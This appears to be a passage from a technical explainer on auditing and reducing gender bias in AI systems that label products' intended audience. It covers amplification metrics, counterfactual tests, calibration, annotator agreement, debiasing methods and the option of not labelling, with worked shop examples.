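Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found other problems with the original measure. One is that it mixes up two kinds of error. In photos with a keyboard, the share of people identified as men had risen from 70% to 83%. This could mean that the model saw a man and wrongly added a keyboard, or that it saw a keyboard and wrongly guessed "man". Wang and Russakovsky separated the two and found that the fault lay in guessing the person's gender. A shop usually knows a product's category already, so its audit needs only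 the version that runs from category to gender:

Δ = P(model's label is g, given the category) − P(reference label is g, given the category)

The directional measure adds Δ to the score if the label g is more common in the category than in the data as a whole, and subtracts it if not. The 2017 measure instead compares g's share of the category with an equal split. Its photo collection contained about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appeared in 56% of the photos with an oven. The measure therefore treated ovens as associated with men, although men were less common in those photos than in the rest of the collection.

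The comparison with the whole collection can produce odd results too. The rise in the female share of the gift shop's cookware from 60% to 85% counts as amplification if 45% of all the shop's products are female, because cookware then leans female. If 75% of the products were female, cookware would lean away from female, and the same rise would count as a reduction in bias. *DPA* (2024) also points out that the directional score is always zero when the reference data are balanced. If half the cookware is female and half male, as in the rest of the shop, a model that labels all of it female raises the female share by 50 points and lowers the male share by 50, and the two changes cancel out. It is safer to publish the plain shares for every category next to any combined score.

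Some apparent amplification comes mostly from a model's overuse of one label across all categories. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model from 2017 identified 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. After they adjusted its cut-off to remove this excess, the average amplification for objects fell from 4 points to 0.1. The gift shop's auditor should therefore check whether the model also overuses "female" for tools and stationery.

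Amplification also misses errors that cancel out and stereotypes in the reference labels. If a model swapped the labels of ten male and ten female pans, it would make 20 errors without changing either share. A model that perfectly reproduced stereotyped reference labels would have an amplification of zero. The choice of reference can change the sign of the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. For the same answers, they measured an amplification of about +14 points against an equal split of "he" and "she", but −13 points against US employment figures.

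### Changing one cue at a time

A counterfactual test changes one cue in a listing and leaves everything else alone. The auditor takes 200 of the gift shop's listings that contain the word "pink", replaces it with "blue" and runs the model again. (If the model also uses photos, the auditor has to recolour those too, or the text and picture will contradict each other.) The label changes for 46 products:

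flip rate = labels that changed / items tested = 46/200 = 23%

The share of answers that change when gender is swapped means little without a comparison, because a model's answers can change for trivial reasons. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a test on 919 medical cases in which researchers changed the patient's gender and, separately, reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. Each edit changed about 15% of the answers. Counting only the gender swaps would have made the model look far more sensitive to gender than it was.

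A model can give different answers to the same question. When Havinga sent one model the same 9,450 questions twice, 135 answers (1.4%) changed. Replacing a man with a woman in questions about decisions such as loans and visas changed 1% to 3.5% of answers across the six models, so this random variation could explain much of the change in the model Havinga retested. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, also reran 500 unchanged cases to measure this variation.

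The gift shop's auditor also reruns the 200 listings unchanged, and four labels flip. Rewording a harmless sentence flips 14. The colour change flips 46 labels, or 23%, which is 32 more than the rewording. That difference, 16% of the listings, is a better estimate of the effect of colour than the full 23%.

The order of the options can also matter. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) repeated its questions with the two options swapped, so that a model's habit of picking the first one would not look like an effect of gender. With three labels, the auditor can shuffle the list to see how much the order affects the results. The auditor also has to discard edits that make no sense. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded gender swaps for pregnant patients, and the gift shop's auditor should leave out pink Himalayan salt.

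### When colour is real evidence

When a product's colour changes, the correct label sometimes changes too. Some manufacturers sell the same travel mug in pink for women and in blue for men. If the label records the maker's intention, a model should label the two mugs differently. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls such cases asymmetric counterfactuals. In its example, from software that detects abusive comments, replacing "black power" with "white power" can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one.

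To find out which label changes are unjustified, the auditor can check how each maker uses colour. Suppose that for 80 of the 200 products, the maker aims the pink and blue versions at different people, and for the other 120 it sells every colour to everyone. Changing the colour changed the label for 18 products in the first group and 28 in the second. Only the 28 changes in the second group are clearly unjustified. But the rates are almost the same, 22.5% and 23.3%, so the model seems to apply a general association between pink and women rather than use colour to work out what a particular maker intended.

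If the shop were asking who a product would suit, changing the product's colour would not justify changing its label, because a blue saucepan cooks the same food as a pink one.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues leave open whether the effect of pink clothing on their models' internal associations is bias or accurately reflects how people use pink. For a product label, that depends on the question the shop has chosen.

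A cleaner test uses a cue that cannot be evidence about the product. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. For comparison, they used a sentence about someone walking down the street. When the background included places or things associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%, although walking past a shop reveals almost nothing about a person. The gift shop's auditor could add "Collect from our branch next to the florist" to some listings and "Collect from our branch next to the bank" to others. Any difference in the labels beyond the usual noise would be an error, whichever question the label is meant to answer.

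Counterfactual tests cover only the cues that the auditor thinks to change. A flip rate of zero also doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, since a model that labels every product female would have the same rate.

### Calibration

Many systems report a confidence with each label, and a shop may accept only the confident ones. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To check this, the auditor groups the 200 cookware labels by confidence:

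| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| About 80% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| About 60% | 40 | 21 | 53% |

The expected calibration error averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = Σ (labels in the group / all labels) × |accuracy − confidence|

This gives 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.12, so the stated confidence is wrong by 12 points on average. The error is larger among the most confident labels for products with no gender word in the listing, where the model is overconfident despite having the least evidence. Of the 100 most confident labels, 60 are for such products, and only 39 of those (65%) are correct. The other 40 are for products with a gender word, and 39 of those are correct.

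Ibrahim and Zaki tested the calibration of 19 language models, meaning how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy, on 18 tasks such as labelling text by its politeness or political leaning. On the median task, Claude Fable 5.1 stated at least 90% confidence for only 19% of items, and 95% of those labels were right. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 86% of items, but was right on only about 64% of them. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that the most accurate of 15 leading models was not the best calibrated.

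A model can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial decision model. Its confidence was quite reliable for features of Indian English, but on a task about empathy it gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items, and only 38% of those answers were correct. They recommend checking each task against a small set of correct labels before trusting any cut-off. None of their tasks was about the gender of an audience, so a shop would have to run its own check.

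A model can be perfectly calibrated and still biased. If "female" were the right label for 60% of cookware, a model that gave every piece that label with 60% confidence would be calibrated but wrong about every male and unisex product. Applying a confidence cut-off can also make the remaining errors more one-sided. Havinga asked the model granite-switch questions about a man and a woman where the only right answer was "unknown". When the model named one of the two anyway, it chose the person who fitted the stereotype 76% of the time. Among the answers confident enough to pass a recommended cut-off, that rose to 85%. An auditor should therefore measure the errors again after applying the shop's cut-off.

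### Disagreement among annotators

The reference labels are less certain than a single column in a table suggests. The gift shop's five annotators all agreed on 90 of the 200 products, split four to one on 60 and three to two on the other 50. If the auditor picks two annotators at random for each product, they will disagree 27% of the time. Given how often the annotators used each label, chance alone would produce disagreement about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha compares the two:

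alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 0.27/0.55 = 0.51

The auditor can compare the model's 69% accuracy with how often the annotators agree with each other. On average, each annotator matches the majority of the other four about 77% of the time, counting a tie as half a match, so the model is about 8 points below the average annotator. But on 22 of the model's 62 errors, all five annotators had given the same answer. Those errors are hard to explain as differences of opinion, so the auditor should read them first.

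Wan, Lin and Kreiss correlated each person's ratings of physical descriptions with the average of everyone else's. They also estimated the highest correlation any model could reach, given the noise in the ratings. Both limits differed by gender, so applying the same limits to every gender would have been misleading.

Annotators can also agree often because they share stereotypes, so those at the gift shop look at the makers' websites instead of relying on their impressions.

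### Prompts that look like a test

The wording of a test can change how much gender bias it measures. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six openly available models short texts about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely the models were to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear" and named a feature. Another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". Two of the four kinds of task they used needed an instruction to work.

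For each pair of prompts, Gao and Kreiss calculated how far the probabilities had moved:

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete change. Suppose "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, "she" stays at 0.3 and "they" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The shift is then 0.3. In the experiment, the average shift was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender usually caused a larger shift, around 0.6, than adding an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as mentioning gender hardly changed its output.

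When the prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, "they" consistently became more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two existing bias tests, the scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

Gao and Kreiss say that ordinary learning could explain the results, since text that discusses gender probably uses pronouns differently from other text. The results therefore do not show that the models recognised a test. Part of the shift may also occur because asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different request from asking for a word. Gao and Kreiss studied descriptions of people, and product labels might shift less.

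The finding still affects how to audit a prompted labeller. Suppose the gift shop's normal prompt asks for 12 attributes at once, including colour, material and gender. An auditor who asks only "Is this product for men, women or everyone?" makes gender much more prominent. If the model labels 140 of 200 pieces of cookware "female" under the auditor's prompt and 170 under the shop's, the auditor will report a female share of 70% when customers get 85%. The auditor should use the shop's prompt word for word, mix the test products into ordinary batches and leave out any remark about fairness. Testing a few other wordings will also show how much the result depends on the prompt.

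Gao and Kreiss also found larger shifts when they counted the words that models chose than when they compared probabilities. For a shop, the chosen labels are the better measure because the shop stores them.

### What outsiders can test

No audit published in 2026 appears to have tested the gender labels on a real shop's products or a platform's posts. The nearest studies look at related tasks. Havinga's test with children's phrases and a similar one in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) concern who wrote a text, not whom it is for. Havinga used only eight phrases without gender cues. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examines messages that models write for men and women. With GPT-4o, the odds of assertive words were about four times as high in the messages for men as in those for women.

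Anyone can test a model that its developer sells access to, even if its inner workings are secret. Havinga put more than 19,000 questions to one such model, Jev, for about a dollar. The results apply only to the version tested. Between two versions of Jev, the share of "non-binary" answers for phrases without a gender cue fell from 66% to 47%, and customers who had asked for the latest version got the new one automatically. Outsiders also don't know the prompt or cut-offs a shop uses with the model, so they can't tell from such a test how the shop labels its products.

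An outsider can learn more from search filters by picking 200 products and checking whether each appears under the men's filter, the women's filter, both or neither. If the filters use the gender label, the outsider can work out most of the labels this way, then compare them with independent reference labels to calculate error rates and bias amplification. This does not show whether a seller or a model chose each label. A seller can find that out by listing real products in pairs that differ only in colour, leaving the gender field empty and checking which filters each one appears under.

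Outsiders cannot check calibration this way, because shops do not display the model's confidence. Posts are harder to test than products, since social platforms rarely let users filter by audience gender. Researchers can still buy adverts and measure who sees them, as Ali and colleagues did on Facebook, but an advert can reach mostly men even if nobody has labelled it.

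## Ways to reduce the bias, and the option of not labelling

A shop whose audit finds a bias can change the data its model learned from, the model's internal numbers, the list of permitted answers or the question. Most research on the first two concerns systems built for other tasks, such as naming the objects in a photo, where developers want the model to ignore gender. A labelling system has to output a gender, so removing everything related to gender would leave it no basis for choosing one. The shop therefore needs a narrower change that stops the model from using the colour pink as a cue but still lets it use "men's" in a product title.

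### Balancing the training data

People who work with AI tend to look to the data first. Di Bonaventura, Nwachukwu and Stoica (2025), in *Wanted*, asked 19 participants at a workshop where developers of a language model should intervene to reduce gender bias, and all of them named the choice of data. (None rated themselves an expert on language models.)

The simplest method is balancing. If 300 of a shop's pink backpacks are labelled female and 100 male, a developer can drop 200 of those labelled female so that pink no longer predicts either label.

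In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested balancing on two collections of photos of people, COCO for objects and imSitu for activities. They removed photos until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women, then trained a model to name the objects or activities. A second model, the attacker, tried to guess each person's gender from the first model's scores. For comparison, another attacker used the correct labels, with random errors added until they were as inaccurate as the first model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

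| Training data | Attacker using the model's scores | Attacker using labels with random errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made the labels nearly useless for guessing gender, but the model still revealed about as much extra information as before. Some of that extra information may come from the model's scores, which gave the attackers more detail than yes-or-no labels. But this was equally true of the original and balanced data, so it cannot explain the lack of improvement.

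Wang and colleagues suspect that bias remains after balancing because of cues that nobody labelled. If children often appear in photos of cooking, and appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, a model can learn to connect cooking with children and so with women. Similarly, a shop that balances its listings for pink still has "princess" and "unicorn" as gender cues. Balancing also discards data. It cut the COCO training set from 22,826 photos to 6,156, and the model's F1 score fell from 0.54 to 0.43.

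Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried balancing on a much larger scale, training more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each. They measured two biases separately: a preference for "man" over "woman" when a picture contained no evidence of either, and a link between gender and occupations. Balanced data reduced both. The preference for "man" depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, while the link with occupations changed gradually with the total amount of balanced training.

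Brief fine-tuning might therefore stop a model from defaulting to "male" for a sweatshirt on a mannequin, but leave much of its association between skateboards and men in place. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also balanced indirect cues, such as computers and briefcases, which further reduced the preference for "man" but made the occupation links worse, probably because the software could not meet so many conditions at once. They conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to ensure fair behaviour in later use.

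### Adding copies with the gender swapped

Developers can instead add examples to the training data. For a listing that reads "Pink backpack for girls" with the label female, software adds a copy that reads "Pink backpack for boys" with the label male. Pink now appears with both labels, so the model has to rely on "girls" and "boys".

Plain swapping can damage a model's language ability because some of the copies contain phrases nobody would write, such as "men's maternity dress". In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama 3, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context. They then dropped the 30% of sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to the smaller model they were correcting.

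The table gives two scores from a standard test. The stereotype score is how often a model chooses a stereotyped word over one that goes against the stereotype, so 50% is ideal. The language score is how often it chooses a meaningful word over a meaningless one, so higher is better, and random choice would score 50%.

| Training | BERT: stereotype score | BERT: language score | GPT-2: stereotype score | GPT-2: language score |
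|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60.0% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| Plain swapping | 58.6% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| Swapping and rewriting | 57.8% | 78.7% | 56.1% | 75.3% |

Rewriting preserved most of the models' language ability, but more than half of the stereotyping remained in BERT and nearly half in GPT-2, both of which are small, old models.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited text from a model's original training, swapping stereotyped pronouns for the opposite ones in documents that mentioned certain professions. They then briefly trained partly trained OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the edited text. These models showed a smaller gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences than models trained on the original text. This is good evidence that the pronouns help cause the bias, but the experiment covered only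 a brief, early part of training, so later text could bring the bias back.

Swapping has had a modest effect on models that process images as well as text. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that it reduced the gender gap by 6%, or by 3% in a version that used a third of the data. The bias was stronger in the image part of CLIP and in the text part of PaliGemma 2, so a developer who corrects only one part may choose the wrong one.

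Swapped copies can also teach a model something false. If a manufacturer aims its pink mug at women, a copy of the listing labelled male misrepresents that intention. Pessach and Poblete avoided invented copies by training only on listings for toys aimed at everyone, but some of the associations remained.

### Removing a gender direction

Another approach is to edit the numbers inside the model. It began with word embeddings, like the ones trained on toy listings. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" gives a direction, and the further a word extends along it, the stronger the word's association with one gender. To remove the association, software subtracts that part of the word's vector:

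w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction scaled to a length of 1, and w · g is how far w extends along g. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", keep their original vectors.

Suppose each word has only two numbers. The first lies along the gender direction, with negative values leaning female, and the second is high for cosmetics and low for tools (all invented):

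| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Mascara | (−0.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| Drill | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| Hammer | (0.5, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |

The word "lipstick" no longer leans towards "he" or "she", but it is still close to "mascara" and far from "drill". A classifier trained on listings that label mascara as female will give lipstick the same label.

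*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this happens with real word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg examined two published sets, one with the gender direction removed and one whose developers had concentrated gender in a single number that could be dropped. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations, half male and half female, and had software sort them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words in the first set and 85.6% in the second. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words identified the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy in the first set and 96.5% in the second. For example, "nurse" had moved away from "she" but stayed close to "receptionist" and "teacher".

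These were the most strongly gendered words, so the associations of milder words are probably harder to recover. Still, a shop would most want to correct strongly gendered products.

Later methods remove more bias but sometimes make the model much worse at handling language. One called INLP repeatedly finds the directions that best predict gender and removes each in turn. In the comparison by Parihar and colleagues, it brought BERT's stereotype score to 49.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. But BERT's language score fell to 50.3%, which means it chose between meaningful and meaningless words about as well as random guessing would.

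INLP and similar methods protect only against simple classifiers that separate the genders with a straight line or flat surface. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aimed to stop more flexible ones too. Their software converts each of a language model's vectors into a new vector, z. A second network then has to rebuild the original from z and the person's gender. Training minimises:

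loss = rebuilding error + λ × dependence between z and gender

The first part pushes z to keep everything needed to rebuild the original, and the second pushes it to leave out gender, which the rebuilding network receives separately. The developers choose λ, the weight of the second part. On short biographies represented by BERT, a classifier could then identify gender only about 56% of the time, while another still identified which of 28 professions the person had about 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, accuracy for professions was about 61% at the same level of erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a related method almost fully erased gender from word vectors when gender had three values, so these methods are not limited to two.

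Simai and colleagues can prove that information about gender is completely removed only under ideal conditions, including that gender is independent of everything worth keeping. A product catalogue does not meet this condition, because knowing that a product is a bra reveals a lot about its audience. Software therefore cannot hide the audience completely without also hiding what the product is. For this reason, Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

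Software can also neutralise gender while a language model is running. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the gender direction in each layer and moved every vector along it to the midpoint between the male and female averages. If texts about men averaged 3 along that direction and texts about women averaged −1, every vector would move to 1. Setting the value to zero instead left some models unable to give valid answers.

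The researchers tested this on models that screen job applicants. Written instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of women and Black applicants. Moving to the midpoint kept the differences below 2.5 points, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

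No single method is best on every test. In *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), adjusting the internal vectors of Mistral 7B raised its score on one gender test from 53.0 to 67.0, while fine-tuning raised it to 59.5. On another test, fine-tuning reached 72.6 and the vector method 62.5.

None of these experiments involved audience labels. A labelling model with its gender direction neutralised might fail to tell "men's" from "women's". Alabdulmohsin and colleagues similarly note that an image model blind to gender might confuse "father" with "mother". The method seems better suited to tasks where gender should make no difference, such as describing the fabric of a sweatshirt.

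### Letting the model decline to answer

A model can also abstain when the evidence is weak. Suppose a shop has 1,000 products and its model labels 12% of them wrongly, which makes 120 wrong labels. If it labels only the 600 it is surest about and gets 3% of those wrong, there are 18 wrong labels and 400 products without one. (All these numbers are invented.)

The shop avoids 102 wrong labels but also gives up 298 correct ones. If a correct label again counts as +1 and a wrong one as −4, labelling everything scores 880 − 480 = 400. Labelling only the surest 600 scores 582 − 72 = 510, so it is better to leave the other 400 unlabelled.

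The average can hide a problem, however. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) warns that abstention can raise overall accuracy while widening the gap between groups. The same 1,000 products might divide like this:

| Products | Number labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's, labelling everything | 900 | 70 | 8% |
| Unisex, labelling everything | 100 | 50 | 50% |
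| Men's and women's, labelling the surest | 590 | 10 | 2% |
| Unisex, labelling the surest | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The overall error rate falls from 12% to 3%, but the rate for unisex products rises from 50% to 80%. The model labels few unisex products, and most of those it does label are items such as hoodies that it classifies as male with high confidence.

Models also differ in how often they abstain. When Havinga added "can't tell" as a possible answer, three of the models chose it for 65% to 75% of phrases with a feminine-coded cue, while granite-switch chose it for only 4%. A shop that changes models could therefore go from leaving most labels blank to leaving almost none blank, even if it keeps the same prompt.

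The shop also has to decide what to do with the 400 unlabelled products. If its men's and women's filters both leave them out, anyone who uses either filter won't see them. Including them in both filters avoids this but adds some irrelevant results.

### A separate label for ambiguous cases

Abstention works better if the model can tell a lack of evidence from content that suits everyone. Kanwar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Overcommitment in the Reasoning of Gendered Economic Memes under Multimodal Ambiguity*, tested this distinction on memes. They collected 2,048 about work and money from social media, using search terms such as "income" and "unemployed" that do not mention gender. Three annotators then decided which gender, if any, each meme presented as earning money or depending on someone else's:

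| Label | Share of memes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 22% | A man on a couch, with the text "Unemployed boyfriend" |
| Women | 24% | A woman with shopping bags, with the text "My salary, my rules" |
| Neutral | 13% | A man and a woman on laptops, with the text "Teamwork makes it work" |
| Ambiguous | 41% | A couple in a restaurant, with the text "So who's paying today?" |

The annotators could choose "men" or "women" only if the text stated the connection or strong visual evidence agreed with the text. They were not to rely on stereotypes or on visual clues alone. The restaurant meme is about money and shows two people, but nothing in it indicates who earns or pays. The annotators agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.74. All three had South Asian backgrounds, and most of their disagreements concerned culturally implied roles, such as housework presented as a contribution.

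Kanwar and colleagues then built a model, CGER-Net, that first estimates how much evidence a meme contains. The estimate, s, is between 0 and 1 and depends on the picture, the text and the length of the text. The model combines it with the evidence like this:

z = s × evidence + (1 − s) × uncertainty

"Evidence" is a vector made from the meme's picture and text, and "uncertainty" is a vector that the model learns to use when evidence is lacking. When s is 0.9, the answer depends mostly on the meme, while at 0.2 it depends mostly on the uncertainty vector, which makes "ambiguous" more likely. Training also penalises the model for answering "men" or "women" when s is low.

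| Model | Accuracy on all memes | Ambiguous memes recognised | Ambiguous memes given a gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.4% | 44% | 37% |
| CLIP after INLP | 71.3% | 47% | 33% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.2% | 50% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 74.5% | 52% | 34% |
| InternVL-Chat | 75.6% | 53% | 30% |
| CGER-Net | 73.8% | 63% | 19% |

CGER-Net gave a gender to fewer of the ambiguous memes than any other model tested, and it was only slightly less accurate than the best. None of the other models is recent. Removing gender directions from CLIP with INLP helped much less. Of the roughly 168 ambiguous memes in the test, CGER-Net wrongly assigned a gender to about 32 and InstructBLIP to about 47. That difference is close to what chance could produce, but CGER-Net's lead over LLaVA-1.6 is more secure.

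The model did worst on memes with little text, where it most needed to avoid guessing. When memes had fewer than 40 characters of text, it assigned a gender to 58% of the ambiguous ones and recognised only 28% as ambiguous. When they had more than 100 characters, it assigned a gender to 14% and recognised 74%. Kanwar and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as cautious when there is little text. A product with a photo and a three-word title would fall into the group with the least text.

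Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Accuracy was 61.2%, 67.4% and 72.1% for short, medium and long texts, but 73.8% overall, which is impossible because an average cannot be higher than all its parts. The paper also says that removing parts of the model slightly improved accuracy, but its figures show a drop of about five points. Without the evidence estimate, the model assigned a gender to 46% of ambiguous memes, so the estimate seems to matter. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

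Human evaluators judged that 79% of the model's written explanations, and 85% of those for ambiguous memes, fitted the evidence. They did not assess the other models' explanations.

The labels apply to the people a meme describes, not its audience, but the annotators' rule would also work for products. A product would need words such as "men's" or a clear statement on the packaging to be labelled "male". An umbrella would be neutral, and a listing that read "Item 4471, good condition" would be ambiguous.

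### Recording what the seller states

A shop can go further and stop asking its model to judge who a product is for. The model would only record a gender that the seller states, together with the words that support it. It would label "Women's running shoes" as "female" and leave the label blank for a pink running shoe whose listing doesn't mention gender. Anyone can check the result by reading the listing.

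Labelling a product only when its title mentions a gender would leave most products blank, because most of Amazon's titles mention none. It would also preserve the sellers' own stereotypes. If a seller wrote "craft kit for girls", the shop would record "female", even though the kit would suit boys just as well. But the seller would be responsible for that claim, and the shop would not add one of its own.

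A clothes shop can replace the gender label with the measurements and cut that shoppers infer from it. The grey sweatshirt's "male" label could become "chest 112 cm, shoulders 48 cm, sleeves 64 cm, straight cut" (invented measurements). A broad-shouldered woman could then find it without knowing her men's size, and a narrow-shouldered man would know to avoid it. A wrong measurement is also easier to correct than a wrong gender label, because someone can check it with a tape measure.

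The disadvantage is that sellers would have more work, because they would have to measure every size in the same way. Some attributes could also become gender labels in effect. If a shop uses "curvy fit" only for women's jeans, a recommender can treat it exactly like "female". Posts have no measurements, but a topic such as "curly hair" or "used cars" can also act as a gender label. The shop can keep the seller's wording in the title for people who search for "men's sweatshirt".

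### Letting users choose

Shops and platforms can also ask people what they want to see. A clothing shop could let shoppers choose menswear, womenswear or both, with both as the default, and let them change the setting for a single visit. Someone buying a present for a brother would not then see men's shirts for the next month. On a social platform, a woman who wants fewer men to see her outfit photos could say so directly instead of adding a baby food hashtag.

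A setting like this removes the need to infer a shopper's gender, but a model still labels the products. If it has wrongly labelled the grey sweatshirt as menswear, a shopper who chooses womenswear won't see it. Many people also never change a default, so the default matters more than the range of options.

One design is unlikely to suit everyone. The AI practitioners at Di Bonaventura and colleagues' workshop agreed about data but differed widely on how they wanted to learn about gender bias in a model. Shoppers' preferences could be different again.

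### Dropping the label

The simplest option is to have no gender label. A shop without one cannot mislabel a product's gender, exclude the product from a gender filter by mistake or pass a wrong label to the model that writes its descriptions. The case is strongest for products like porridge and saucepans, which a gender label does not describe.

The cost is that some people will see less of what they want. How much less depends on how strongly men's and women's interests differ. In the invented camping-stove example, 6% of men and 5% of women would click. Compare that with a fitted men's shirt that 6% of men and 1% of women would click:

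| Product | Clicks with the label (900 men, 100 women) | Clicks without it (500 men, 500 women) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping stove | 59 | 55 | 7% |
| Fitted men's shirt | 55 | 35 | 36% |

A shop could therefore drop the label for stoves with little loss and keep it for shirts. For products that have been on sale for a while, the loss is smaller than these figures, because by then the shop can use each shopper's past behaviour instead.

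That behaviour is also the main reason to doubt that dropping the label would achieve much. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, trained one recommender on the films that 6,040 people had rated and another on the music that 19,972 people had played. Neither received anyone's gender. Each recommender represents a user as a list of numbers, from which a separate classifier could identify gender with a balanced accuracy of about 71% for films and 72% for music. Balanced accuracy averages the results for men and women, so guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because 71.7% of the film users were men. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) also gives 71.7% as the limit for guessing gender without any personal data.

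A shop that deletes its gender field could still end up sorting products by gender. If people who buy a certain hoodie also tend to buy shaving foam, the recommender can learn to show the hoodie mostly to men. Without the field, nobody can easily count how many "male" products women see.

Ganhör and colleagues also tried to remove the information about gender that the recommender had learned. During training, a second network predicted each user's gender, and the software adjusted the recommender to make those predictions fail. A new classifier's balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell to 57% for films and 61% for music, so some information about gender remained, as it had in the word vectors.

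They measured the cost in relevance with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when items the user really chose appear near the top of the recommendations:

| Recommender | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at its best point in training | 0.621 | 0.211 |
| Ordinary, at the end of training | 0.591 | 0.206 |
| With gender partly removed | 0.593 | 0.206 |

The recommendations from the system altered to remove gender were about 5% less relevant for films and 2% less relevant for music than those from the ordinary recommender at its best. But the ordinary recommender lost just as much relevance by the end of its training, and the researchers had mostly used versions of the altered one from the last stages of training. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training for too long rather than from removing gender.

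This experiment removed information about users, so it does not measure what a shop would lose by deleting the labels on its products. A shop could find out by hiding the label from its recommender for a random half of its customers, one category at a time, and comparing what the two halves buy.

A gender label can do harm even if a recommender would relearn gender from behaviour without it. A strict filter on the label keeps hiding men's hoodies from a woman who keeps buying them, whereas a recommender that follows behaviour can adapt to her. Removing the label would also improve descriptions, since eBay's models rarely added a gender to products that had none. A shop could delete the field from its live catalogue but keep checked labels for a few hundred products, for its auditors only, so that they can still see the remaining sorting by gender.
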